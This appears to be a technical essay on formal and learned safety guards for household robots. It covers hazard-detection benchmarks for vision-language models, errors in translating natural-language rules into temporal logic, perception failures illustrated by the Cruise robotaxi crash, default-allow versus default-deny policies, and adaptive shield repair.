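There is good evidence that vision-language models know about hazards. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response in EmbodiSafety, its explanation of the risk was also acceptable more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o, a much older model, recognized nearly all the known constraints when Brunke and colleagues asked about them one at a time. Few engineers could list as many household hazards as a current model can.

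Models apply this knowledge less reliably when unprompted. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark from HomeSafe-Bench, let models explore a simulated home and report whatever looked dangerous. The hazards included paper beside a stove, appliances in a sink and knives within a child's reach. A model had 20 steps to walk, turn, look up or down and file reports.

GPT-5.5 found 31.2% of the hazards, and 30.4% of its reports were correct. The best model, Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 34.7% on F1, which combines these two percentages. A person scored 98.0% on a sample of the same tasks.

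Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 every candidate hazard from ten angles, told it what the hazard was supposed to be, and kept only the cases it confirmed as visible and dangerous. GPT-5.5 had therefore already recognized each kind of hazard in the test when it was pointed out. Without being told what to look for, it found 57.1% of the tripping hazards but only 9.0% of the fire hazards.

Poor exploration explains some of this. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its score fell only from 30.8% to 28.4% when it could not walk. Lack of training explains some of it too, since a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 18.7% to 45.3% after practice in other simulated homes. A guard also has an easier task than an inspector, because it can check one microwave instead of a whole house. Even so, an engineer who relies on a model should probably have it examine specific objects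 and actions rather than just ask it whether everything looks all right.

None of these benchmarks quite tests hazards that nobody listed. GPT-5.6 expanded EmbodiSafety's scenarios from categories that the benchmark's designers had specified, and Gemini 3 Pro helped to collect the causes of danger for HomeSafe-Bench. The hazards are missing from an engineer's specification, but language models helped to produce most of them, so the tests are likely to omit dangers that a language model would not generate.

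The premise that models can see the relevant facts has the weakest support. In EmbodiSafety, GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the image tasks fully right, compared with 32.3% when given only the text and 13.2% when given only the image. Much of the score therefore reflects how well the model reads instructions. Wording can't reveal some hazards, since "Switch on the microwave" reads the same with or without a fork inside. The sequences depend more on vision, and removing their images lowered the score from 57.4% to 22.2%.

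The benchmarks also leave out the hardest cases for a camera. Cui and colleagues discarded frames in which an important object was hidden or blurred by motion, and Yao and colleagues kept only hazards that were clearly visible. These choices are reasonable for a fair test, but they exclude hazards such as a fork hidden under food. Pu and colleagues, who used moving scenes, found that models often overlooked important objects. Some hazards also depend on facts that no image shows, such as a guest's peanut allergy.

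### What a test without misses can show

Suppose an engineer tests a learned guard on n hazardous cases and it misses none. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the test fails to exclude with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 cases and no misses, the miss rate is probably below 0.1%. One miss raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the engineer would then need roughly 4,750 cases in all to bring it back to 0.1%. If a robot proposes ten hazardous actions a day, a 0.1% miss rate still means three or four misses a year.

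Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 278 harmful goals in EmbodiSafety's image tasks and none of the 79 in its sequences. These results are compatible with true acceptance rates of up to 1.1% for the image tasks and 3.7% for the sequences.

It is easy to overestimate how many independent cases a dataset contains. Three thousand photographs of forks in the same microwave are closer to one case than to 3,000. Farooq and colleagues had nearly 35,000 frames from 25 recordings. Because neighboring frames are almost identical, they compared the models by recording rather than by frame.

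The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. It does not cover a home with different appliances, and it no longer holds if the supplier updates the VLM or the robot gets a planner that makes different mistakes. Collecting hazardous cases also takes a lot of work. If 1% of actions are hazardous, finding 3,000 hazardous ones requires recording and labeling about 300,000 actions from ordinary use. An engineer can generate the cases instead, as in the benchmarks, but the bound then applies only to generated scenes.

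### The EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers who sell robots in the European Union will need such evidence to comply with the EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), is meant to address new risks from technologies such as autonomous mobile machines and AI. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, and machines that reach the market before that date fall under the old directive.

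Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that an independent body must assess, so a manufacturer can't simply declare that its product conforms. The list includes safety components whose behavior wholly or partly evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in to perform a safety function. A VLM that decides whether a robot may act seems to perform a safety function. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that learned from data but no longer changes once the robot is on sale.

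According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation, so they no longer apply through the EU's AI Act. Industry groups also asked the European Commission in 2026, in a *Joint industry position*, to postpone the assessment rules for AI systems by at least 24 months. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the July amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

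## Translating rules into logic and sensor data into symbols

Formal guards also rely on learned models, usually for two steps. A language model often translates a person's sentence into a formula, and a vision system decides whether each symbol in the formula is currently true. Like a shield's guarantee, the guard's proof assumes that both steps were done correctly but does not verify them.

### Three formulas for "don't leave the stove on"

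Suppose an owner tells the robot, "Don't leave the stove on." Let *lit* mean that the burner is burning, *kitchen* that the robot is in the kitchen, and *done* that the robot is reporting its task as finished. A language model could reasonably produce any of these formulas:

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Off eventually | G (*lit* → F ¬*lit*) | whenever the burner is lit, it goes out at some later step |
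| Off before leaving | G (*lit* → *kitchen*) | whenever the burner is lit, the robot is in the kitchen |
| Off when done | G (*done* → ¬*lit*) | whenever the robot reports that it has finished, the burner is out |

All three parse, and an owner skimming them might accept any one, but two short traces show that they differ. In the first, the robot lights the burner, fetches salt from the pantry, comes back, switches the burner off and reports that it has finished. In the second, it stays in the kitchen but reports that it has finished, then switches the burner off a minute later.

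| Trace | Off eventually | Off before leaving | Off when done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip to the pantry | kept | broken | kept |
| Early report | kept | kept | broken |

It takes two traces to separate the three formulas, because each trace can only keep or break a formula.

"Off eventually" is in effect the open-ended burner rule, which a monitor can't enforce. A person can break "off before leaving" by lighting the burner while the robot is in the living room, and the robot can't prevent that. "Off when done" lets the robot leave in the middle of a task with the burner on. The owner probably meant something closer to a time limit, which none of the three expresses.

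### How often translations keep their meaning

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying what language-model agents do. Their main evidence is a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into the planning language PDDL preserved the original meaning. A checker that uses a wrong translation can report "no violation" for a dangerous plan, a failure they call false assurance.

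*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 pairs, each containing an English description of a planning problem and a correct PDDL version. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A program converts the model's PDDL and the correct version into graphs and checks whether they describe the same problem. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. The best model with extra training was correct in 34.2%.

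These figures are weak evidence about safety rules written today, because each problem describes a starting state and a goal but contains no safety rule. Many of the errors also had an unusual cause. The models added object types that the supplied definitions did not use, apparently repeating a pattern from their training data.

Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on about 60 Planetarium tasks. GPT-5.5 preserved the meaning in 93.2% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 96.7% at the first attempt, and in all 60 after a program returned its errors for repair. With the same prompt, the small GPT-4.1 mini managed only 18.3% at the first attempt, so most of the improvement comes from the models rather than the prompt. Even with no errors in 60 tasks, the true error rate could still be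 as high as 5%, and the task descriptions were closer to PDDL than an owner's speech would be.

The best current evidence on translating natural language into linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. They count a translation as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the reference formula, a condition a program can check. They also built a translator small enough to run on a robot, which picks operators and symbols from a list instead of writing text.

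| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested rules of kinds absent from the small translator's training | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The rover's commands are easier to translate because they use a fixed list of 36 symbols and a limited set of command types. Nested rules, in which one temporal condition contains another, are harder. In one example, each time the robot comes to a certain street, it must stay out of a parking lot until it reaches a particular house.

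The small translator can only produce valid formulas, but a fifth of its errand formulas were wrong. Its menu could express 99.4% of the reference formulas, so nearly all of these errors were wrong choices from the menu. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows that other automatic checks also help little. Of its translator's outputs, 86.2% were valid, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Therefore, at most about a third of the formulas that passed these checks were correct.

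A translator can also get the logic right but link a symbol to the wrong object. If the rule "off before leaving" is about the stove but *lit* refers to the oven, the formula doesn't check the stove. *GinSign* (2025) reports tests in which two older translators got the formula's structure right 95% to 100% of the time, but got both the structure and the symbols right only 39% to 74% of the time.

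Each test sentence in these studies has one reference answer, so the scores don't measure whether a model would notice that "don't leave the stove on" has several readings. Schön and colleagues also required their translators to work without asking the user, which is sensible for an underground rover but unnecessary for a kitchen robot.

### Ways to catch a wrong formula

An engineer can have several models translate the same sentence and use a program to test whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the program can produce a trace that satisfies one formula but violates another, such as the trip to the pantry. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In Planetarium, for example, different models wrongly added object types.

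The robot can then present the separating trace to the owner as a question, such as "May I fetch salt while the burner is on?", which the owner can answer without knowing logic. But k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ formulas, and the owner can choose only among formulas that the models proposed. If none of them includes a time limit, the owner's answers can't add one. Dantas and colleagues note that a new kind of task has no correct traces to test against, so a person has to judge each trace.

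Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that the owner can compare it with the original request. A program with fixed templates produces a clumsy but exact sentence, such as "Whenever the burner is lit, the robot is in the kitchen." A language model would write a smoother sentence, but it might translate all three stove formulas as "The robot will not leave the stove on", which would hide how they differ.

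Rosa and colleagues leave explaining the result to the user for future work, but they tested a model as a critic that compares each description with its PDDL version. It agreed with human judgment in 13 of 24 cases, accepting three of the seven wrong versions and rejecting eight of the 17 right ones. The sample is tiny, and a current model would probably do better than the critic they used, GPT-4.1 mini. However, a critic can still make the same mistake as the translator.

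Expert review seems to be the most reliable remedy. It eliminated the remaining violations in the household tests of Yang and colleagues' safety chip. But experts are expensive, and formal conditions can contradict the instructions even in established tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the survey by Li and colleagues, cites an analysis of failed robot runs. In about a quarter of them, the test's success condition contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction didn't mention.

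Other systems ask clarifying questions or split a long requirement into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The manufacturer of a household robot could reasonably have experts write and test the common kitchen rules once, so that a model would translate only the rules an owner adds.

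### The hidden fork, from camera to rule

A guard with a correct formula can still fail if its symbols are wrong. Schön and colleagues map physical states to symbols with a labeling function L, which assigns to each state x the set L(x) of symbols that are true in it. A robot has only an estimate x̂ of its state from its sensors, so its guard checks L(x̂), and the proof applies to the sequence of estimates rather than the physical states.

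Someone also has to choose the symbols. In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) reduce a full state description to a list of yes-or-no symbols that LTL rules can use. They wrote the list for the video game Minecraft by hand. For simulated household tasks, a program starts with the symbols that the goals and safety rules need, then adds others that change during trial runs. If a list leaves out materials, as the state that SAGE tracks does, the rules can't refer to metal.

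Suppose the list does include *metal*, and the fork lies in a bowl of pasta with only one tine showing. An error at any of the first three steps below can make even a perfect rule fail.

1. **Detection.** An object detector outlines things in the camera image and gives each a score. The tine gets 0.3 for "fork", and the detector reports only objects that score at least 0.5.
2. **World model.** Even if the detector reports the fork, the robot must record that it is in the bowl and not behind it, and that it is metal and not plastic. It must also keep the record after sauce has covered the tine.
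3. **Symbol.** A program looks through the recorded contents of the microwave. It finds a bowl and pasta, so it sets *metal* to false.
4. **Rule.** The guard checks G ¬(*running* ∧ *metal*), finds no violation, and lets the robot switch the microwave on.

The proof covers only the fourth step. Perception research suggests that the other steps fail fairly often. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 detectors, based on vision-language models, that judged whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Deciding whether "bowl inside the microwave" has become true is much the same problem.

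### The Cruise robotaxi

A driverless car acted on a false description of this kind in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either pulling the car out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this impact as lateral, so the car pulled over with the pedestrian beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

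Cruise also commissioned an engineering investigation. According to Cruise's summary, the car should have made an emergency stop but pulled over because it had misclassified the crash. The car's map contributed, because the software failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. The investigators found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense, since the car responded as designed to a false description of the crash.

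Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from the investigation reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The front bumper touched the pedestrian first, but the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off again, before remote staff had connected. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because it registered an anomaly in its motion, caused by a slipping wheel.

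The car's description of the world no longer included a person it had been tracking seconds earlier, much as a kitchen robot might delete a fork once sauce covers it. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least a decision from the remote staff. Such a rule would have been more robust because it needs fewer symbols. By Cruise's account, the software had recognized a collision with a pedestrian but was wrong about the side, so a rule to stay put after any such collision would have kept the car still. Staying in a traffic lane has its own risks, which is why the car had the option to pull over.

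Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It reported that with the update, the car would have remained stationary.

### Symbols that may be unknown

A guard can be more careful if its symbols have three values: true, false and unknown. In the usual three-valued logic, "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise. If *metal* is unknown, *running* ∧ *metal* is false while the microwave is off and unknown once it is on. The guard therefore has to settle the question only when the robot proposes to press the switch. (A monitor's "inconclusive" verdict is different: it concerns what the robot will do later, while "unknown" concerns what is true now.)

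The simplest policy is to assume the dangerous value when a fact is unknown, but which value is dangerous depends on the rule. For the microwave, the safer assumption is that *metal* is true. During a handover, one rule might let the robot open its gripper only if the person is holding the cup, and another might forbid pulling the arm back while the person is holding it. If the robot can't tell whether the person is holding the cup, the safe assumption is "no" for the gripper rule and "yes" for the arm rule. An engineer therefore can't use one cautious value throughout the world model. Applying both assumptions also leaves the robot standing still with the cup in its hand.

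This caution causes many false blocks. Suppose food hides the bottom of 60% of the bowls that a robot warms, and 1% of all bowls contain metal. In 10,000 lunches, the guard would stop the robot about 6,000 times, and at most 100 of those stops would be justified.

Three-valued symbols also help only if the perception system outputs "unknown" when it is uncertain. Cruise's software classified the impact as lateral, so a rule for unknown impacts would not have applied.

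Lowering the detection threshold is a finer adjustment. The table gives an imaginary example with one detector and 10,000 bowls, 100 of which contain a partly visible metal object.

| Threshold | Metal objects caught | False alarms | Share of alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 95 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 99 of 100 | 5,940 of 9,900 | 2% |

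An engineer can calibrate the threshold with conformal prediction, which here limits misses instead of false alarms. They photograph 99 bowls that contain partly visible metal, run the detector on them, and take the fifth-lowest score as the threshold. If a new bowl with metal comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5 in 100. That 5% is an average, so if only two of the 99 photographs showed foil lids, the detector could miss most foil lids and still meet the limit.

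If a fork is completely hidden, the image is the same as that of a bowl without a fork, so no threshold can distinguish the two. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector raises an alarm 20% of the time in both cases. A cheap metal detector beside the microwave would probably help more than further calibration.

### Combining the error rates

Suppose models have translated 90% of the rules correctly, and perception detects 95% of the hazards that the rules cover. If a wrong rule blocks nothing and the errors are independent, a perfect checker blocks

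0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855,

or 85.5% of the covered hazards. It misses about one in seven without making a mistake of its own.

Whether the two kinds of error are independent makes little difference. The guard would block 85% of unsafe actions if the errors never coincided, and 90% if every detection failure fell under a rule that was already wrong. The number of symbols in a rule has a larger effect. If a rule needs three symbols and the robot reads each correctly 95% of the time, all three are right in about 86% of cases, and the guard blocks only about 77% of unsafe actions.

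Claude Opus 5.5's best and worst translation scores from Schön and colleagues, combined with the same 95% for detection, give results of about 92% for the rover commands and 70% for the nested rules. These figures are rough because a wrong formula may also be too strict and cause false blocks instead of misses.

The average also doesn't show that a wrong formula fails every time until someone corrects it, whereas a detector that misses a fork today may well detect it tomorrow from another angle. If one of ten rules is wrong and it covers half of the hazards in a particular kitchen, the guard blocks only 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of the covered hazards. An engineer with limited time should therefore check the rules for the most common and most severe hazards first.

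## Incomplete specifications

These percentages count only the hazards that some rule covers. A kitchen also contains other hazards, which even perfect translations and sensors wouldn't help a guard catch.

Let H be the set of traces in which the robot does something hazardous, and let φ be the specification. The specification is incomplete if some trace that could really occur belongs to the set

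{σ in H : σ satisfies φ}.

The guard will allow every trace in this set while working as designed. A specification also counts as incomplete here if the environment model omits something that can happen, or if rules conflict without an order of priority.

### Six gaps in a kitchen's rules

| What is missing | Kitchen example | Response of a monitor or shield |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The robot microwaves an egg in its shell, but the only microwave rule is about metal. | None |
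| A symbol | Oil overheats in a pan, but the world model records only that the burner is on. | None |
| The right threshold | A rule allows drinks of up to 70 °C, and the robot hands a toddler one at 65 °C. | None |
| A correct assumption | The shield's model assumes that pressing the switch puts the burner out, but the switch sticks. | None if the rule is about the switch, a late alarm if it is about the flame |
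| A priority | The burner deadline is about to expire, but someone is standing at the stove and the robot must stay 0.5 m away from people. | The monitor reports a violation whatever the robot does, and the shield has no action to allow |
| The time after the task | The robot leaves cooked rice on the counter, and someone eats it the next day and falls ill. | None, because the trace has ended |

A missing rule is the easiest gap to close once somebody notices it, because the engineer only has to write one more formula. A missing symbol is harder to fix. If two states have the same symbols and the same history, every formula has the same value in both, even if the oil is at 150 °C in one and 300 °C in the other. The guard must then allow an action in both states or block it in both. The engineer can add a temperature sensor or limit how long oil may stay on the burner, though a time limit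 will also interrupt some harmless frying.

The wrong threshold for drinks is also partly due to a missing symbol. Lowering the limit to 50 °C would protect the toddler but stop the robot from serving an adult a normal cup of tea, so the rule needs a symbol for who is drinking.

The deadline rule does not account for the sticking switch, because *off* in the rule means only that the robot has pressed the switch. If the shield brings the robot back in time to press it, the trace satisfies the rule even though the burner is still lit. If the engineer rewrites the rule to refer to the flame, a monitor will detect the problem, but only after the deadline has passed. A shield may not help at that point, because its behavior is undefined once the environment has broken an assumption (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding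 in Reinforcement Learning*).

Engineers can find conflicts between rules before the robot runs. The deadline rule and the distance rule are satisfiable together, since many traces keep both, but they must also be realizable, meaning that the robot always has a permitted action whatever the environment does. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check this in advance for robots with continuous positions and speeds. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules or the robot. The check finds only conflicts that can occur in the model, so it will miss the one between the deadline and distance rules if nobody in the model ever stands at the stove.

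In the rice example, the engineer could forbid the robot from reporting that it has finished while perishable food is on the counter. This rule applies before the trace ends, but someone has to foresee that food left out could make someone ill a day later.

### The qualification problem

Researchers met a similar difficulty decades ago when they tried to describe when ordinary actions succeed. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

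His solution was to let a program assume that the boat will work unless something prevents it, and that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the program later learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat will work. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, since adding a premise never invalidates a proof.

A guard that allows every action its rules don't forbid makes the same jump:

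Heating the food is safe unless something makes it unsafe, and the rules list everything that can make it unsafe.

McCarthy accepts that someone solving a river-crossing puzzle may assume no sea monster will swallow the boat, but at a real river he regards this as a hypothesis that is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A shield's proof relies on that hypothesis as a premise.

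Safety conditions are probably harder to list completely than the conditions for success that McCarthy had in mind. A rower without oars soon discovers the missing condition because the boat doesn't move, but a robot can microwave food in an unsuitable plastic tub a hundred times without anyone noticing a problem.

### The argument that guards catch only foreseen hazards

Obi and colleagues' charge that constraint checks are blind to whatever the engineer didn't consider rests on an argument with four premises:

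1. A formal guard stops an action only if the action breaks a rule or could make a violation unavoidable.
2. The rules forbid only what their authors wrote down.
3. Authors write down only hazards they have thought of.
4. Nobody thinks of every hazard in an open environment such as a home.

Therefore, some hazardous actions will get past the guard.

The first two premises are true almost by definition, and the qualification problem supports the fourth. The third is the weak one, because a rule forbids a whole set of traces, and that set may include hazards the rule's author never imagined.

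Limits on speed, force and distance are the best examples. An engineer who limits the arm's contact force to protect the owner also protects a visitor, a dog and a glass door. The engineer only needed to foresee that hard contact does damage. The argument is therefore much too pessimistic about collisions.

Many kitchen hazards involve very little force from the robot. Pressing a microwave button with 5 newtons over 3 millimeters takes 0.015 joules. An 800-watt microwave running for two minutes then delivers 96,000 joules, more than six million times as much. A limit on the arm's motion could prevent a resulting fire only if it were strict enough to stop the button press, which would make the robot useless.

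An engineer can write broad rules about appliances too. The rule "Never leave a heat source running with nobody in the kitchen" would give someone a chance to put out a fire from oil, foil or a tea towel, even if the engineer had only one of these in mind. It would not stop the egg from bursting or help with the rice. Broad rules therefore let a guard cover new cases of a known mechanism, such as impact or unattended heat, but not mechanisms that nobody considered.

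### Default-allow and default-deny

Another way to handle missing rules is to switch the guard from default-allow, which permits every action that no rule forbids, to default-deny, which blocks every action that isn't on a list of safe ones. Default-deny can stop a hazard that nobody has thought of. AgentSpec's list of things that may get wet did this for pouring, by blocking pours onto anything not on the list.

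Suppose a robot proposes to heat ten things. One guard forbids heating anything that contains metal and permits the rest. Another permits heating only soup in a ceramic bowl and milk in a mug.

| Item to heat | Hazardous? | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup in a ceramic bowl | no | allows | allows |
| Milk in a mug | no | allows | allows |
| Vegetables in a glass dish | no | allows | false block |
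| Rice in a ceramic bowl | no | allows | false block |
| A bread roll on a plate | no | allows | false block |
| Beans in an open tin | yes | blocks | blocks |
| An egg in its shell | yes | miss | blocks |
| Stew in a sealed plastic tub | yes | miss | blocks |
| A dry tea towel | yes | miss | blocks |
| Soup in a ceramic bowl, with a fork under the surface | yes | miss | miss |

The default-allow guard misses four of the five hazards and blocks none of the five safe items. The default-deny guard misses one hazard but blocks three of the safe items. Its false-block rate might be much lower in everyday use, since most households heat the same few things and the owner can add to the list.

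Neither guard would stop a robot from microwaving a bowl of soup with a fork in it. "Soup in a ceramic bowl" is safe only if there is no fork in the bowl, the soup isn't already boiling, the bowl has no metallic glaze, and so on. The qualification problem therefore recurs within each entry on the list. Default-deny blocks actions that aren't on the list, but it still allows a listed action that is dangerous for a reason the list doesn't anticipate.

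Blocking an action can also cause harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that stop to avoid a crash and then hold up emergency vehicles. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, including a collision with a fire truck. A guard that counts stopping as safe would have prevented some collisions, but would not have flagged a stationary robotaxi blocking an emergency vehicle. Similarly, a default-deny guard in a kitchen might prevent a robot from moving a smoking pan because that isn't on its list of permitted actions.

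Whether to block or allow unlisted actions by default depends on how likely they are to be hazardous and how bad the harm would be. For the owner who considers a fire 200 times as bad as an interruption, blocking all unlisted actions is worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of them are hazardous, the same threshold as for a single action. The share is probably above that for unlisted things a robot could put in a microwave. It is probably lower for things it could pick up from a carpet, where the worst outcome is usually a broken toy. It therefore seems sensible to block unlisted actions that involve heat, blades, chemicals or medicines, and to allow them for most tidying. Actions that end a danger, such as switching off a burner, should be listed as allowed from the start.

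### Adding rules during operation

The third reply is that a specification can be updated over time. An engineer can add a rule after each accident or near miss. SafeGate requests a new template when it identifies a hazard that no existing template covers, and a language model can also write rules for the robot's current scene.

How much this helps depends on how many rare hazards there are. Suppose the rules omit 1,000 kinds of hazard, and each occurs on average once in 100,000 errands. The robots then meet an unlisted hazard in 1% of errands. Suppose also that an engineer notices each kind of hazard the first time it occurs and immediately writes a perfect rule for it.

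| Errands completed | Kinds of hazard still without a rule | Errands with an unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | about 368 | 0.37% |
| 300,000 | about 50 | 0.05% |

A hundred robots that each run ten errands a day would complete 300,000 errands in 300 days, while a single robot would need more than 80 years to gather the same experience. But the fleet would first have to encounter about 950 hazards without protection, which may be tolerable if the result is a scorched saucepan but not if it is a house fire.

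The calculation is also too favorable for harm that appears late. If someone falls ill from the rice, they may blame a restaurant, and no engineer will hear about it.

### Monitoring the environment assumptions

Some gaps become visible before they cause harm, because the environment visibly departs from the shield's model. An engineer can check for this by separating the specification into assumptions about the environment, A, and guarantees for the robot, G. The whole specification is then

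A → G.

The formula A → G is true whenever A is false. If the switch sticks, the kitchen can burn without violating the formula, so a second monitor has to check A separately. For the switch, the assumption is G (*off* → X ¬*lit*), which means that the burner is always out one step after the robot presses the switch. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this fails, while the robot is still at the stove and can press again or call someone.

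This works for assumptions that a finite trace can violate, but not for "the person will eventually leave the doorway", because however long the person has stayed, they could still leave later. Georgescu and colleagues suggest issuing a warning when such an event is long overdue.

A shield can also learn its environment model from experience. Georgescu and colleagues describe some earlier methods that refine a model of the dynamics from data, and others that keep the states and transitions fixed and update only the probabilities. A kitchen shield that updates only probabilities could learn that people block the doorway one time in ten, but not that the switch sticks if its model has no transition for that. Methods that learn more of the model usually recover strong guarantees only after the model has become accurate enough, so the robot is least protected when its surroundings are new.

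### Adaptive repair of GR(1) specifications

Georgescu and colleagues' method changes the written assumptions. It uses Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a part of LTL whose formulas have the form A → G, where A is the assumptions and G is the guarantees. Both sides may contain conditions on the starting state, rules for each step, and requirements that something happen infinitely often. Building a shield from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas building one from a general LTL specification takes doubly exponential time.

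Their main example is a pump in a mine. It must run after high water, to prevent flooding, and stay off after methane, to prevent an explosion:

G (*high* → X *pump*) and G (*methane* → X ¬*pump*).

The two rules conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the engineer assumes that they never do. When they do, the repair proceeds as follows:

1. A program that monitors the assumptions detects the violation and pauses the agent.
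2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed trace. Here it can simply delete the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A second program checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it builds a new shield.
4. If they aren't, it works out how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees until they are realizable, and the second program then builds the shield.

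In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The program could also have restored realizability by weakening the methane rule, but that would have allowed pumping in an explosive atmosphere. Weakening the flood rule instead depends on the judgment that an explosion is worse than a flood. In the kitchen conflict, someone would likewise have to decide whether the burner or the person's space comes first.

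The researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them where it didn't. Rewards are negative because they count costs such as electricity, so values closer to zero are better.

| Agent or controller | Tests that kept the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with the original shield | 0% | −747 |
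| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield followed the rules with a much smaller loss of performance than the fixed controller, although it overrode the agent in about 19% of steps. The success rates somewhat overstate safety because they measure compliance with the weakened rules, under which a mine that floods while methane is present still counts as a success.

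The second test used the submarine game Seaquest. In the original model, oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once 48 units were left. The repair allowed for either rate and dropped two diver-rescue goals that could no longer be guaranteed. With the adaptive shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen, while the original shield failed in every test.

The change came while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface. According to the specification, it rises 4 units per step from a maximum depth of 92, so it can surface in 23 steps. At the faster rate of oxygen use, that takes 46 units, and it had 48 left. If the change had come at 40 units, the original shield could already have let the submarine go too deep to surface in time, and no repair would have saved it.

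A kitchen robot could use the same procedure for the sticking switch. After the first failure, the program might weaken the assumption to "the burner goes out after one or two presses". A trip to the hall and back uses two of the three actions before the deadline, leaving time for only one press. The new shield would therefore keep the robot at the stove until the burner is out. Pausing for the repair is risky while the burner is lit, and Georgescu and colleagues note that the search can become slow for large specifications.

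The repair can't add the rule about eggs. Georgescu and colleagues prove that every trace that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the repaired ones, so the repair never forbids a kind of harm that the old guarantees allowed. The new shield may block more actions, but only because it accounts for more possible events while enforcing the same or weaker guarantees. An exploding egg also wouldn't trigger the repair, because it violates no assumption about switches or doorways.

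### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Car manufacturers face the same problem, since nobody can list every situation on public roads. Their standard for it is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for example because the software can't interpret an unusual road sign. An older series, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. In the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, an "insufficiency of specification" is a specification that leads to hazardous behavior under certain conditions, and it can be known or unknown.

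The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), engineers evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design where the risk is too high. They can't do that for unknown hazardous scenarios, so they have to show statistically that the remaining risk is low enough.

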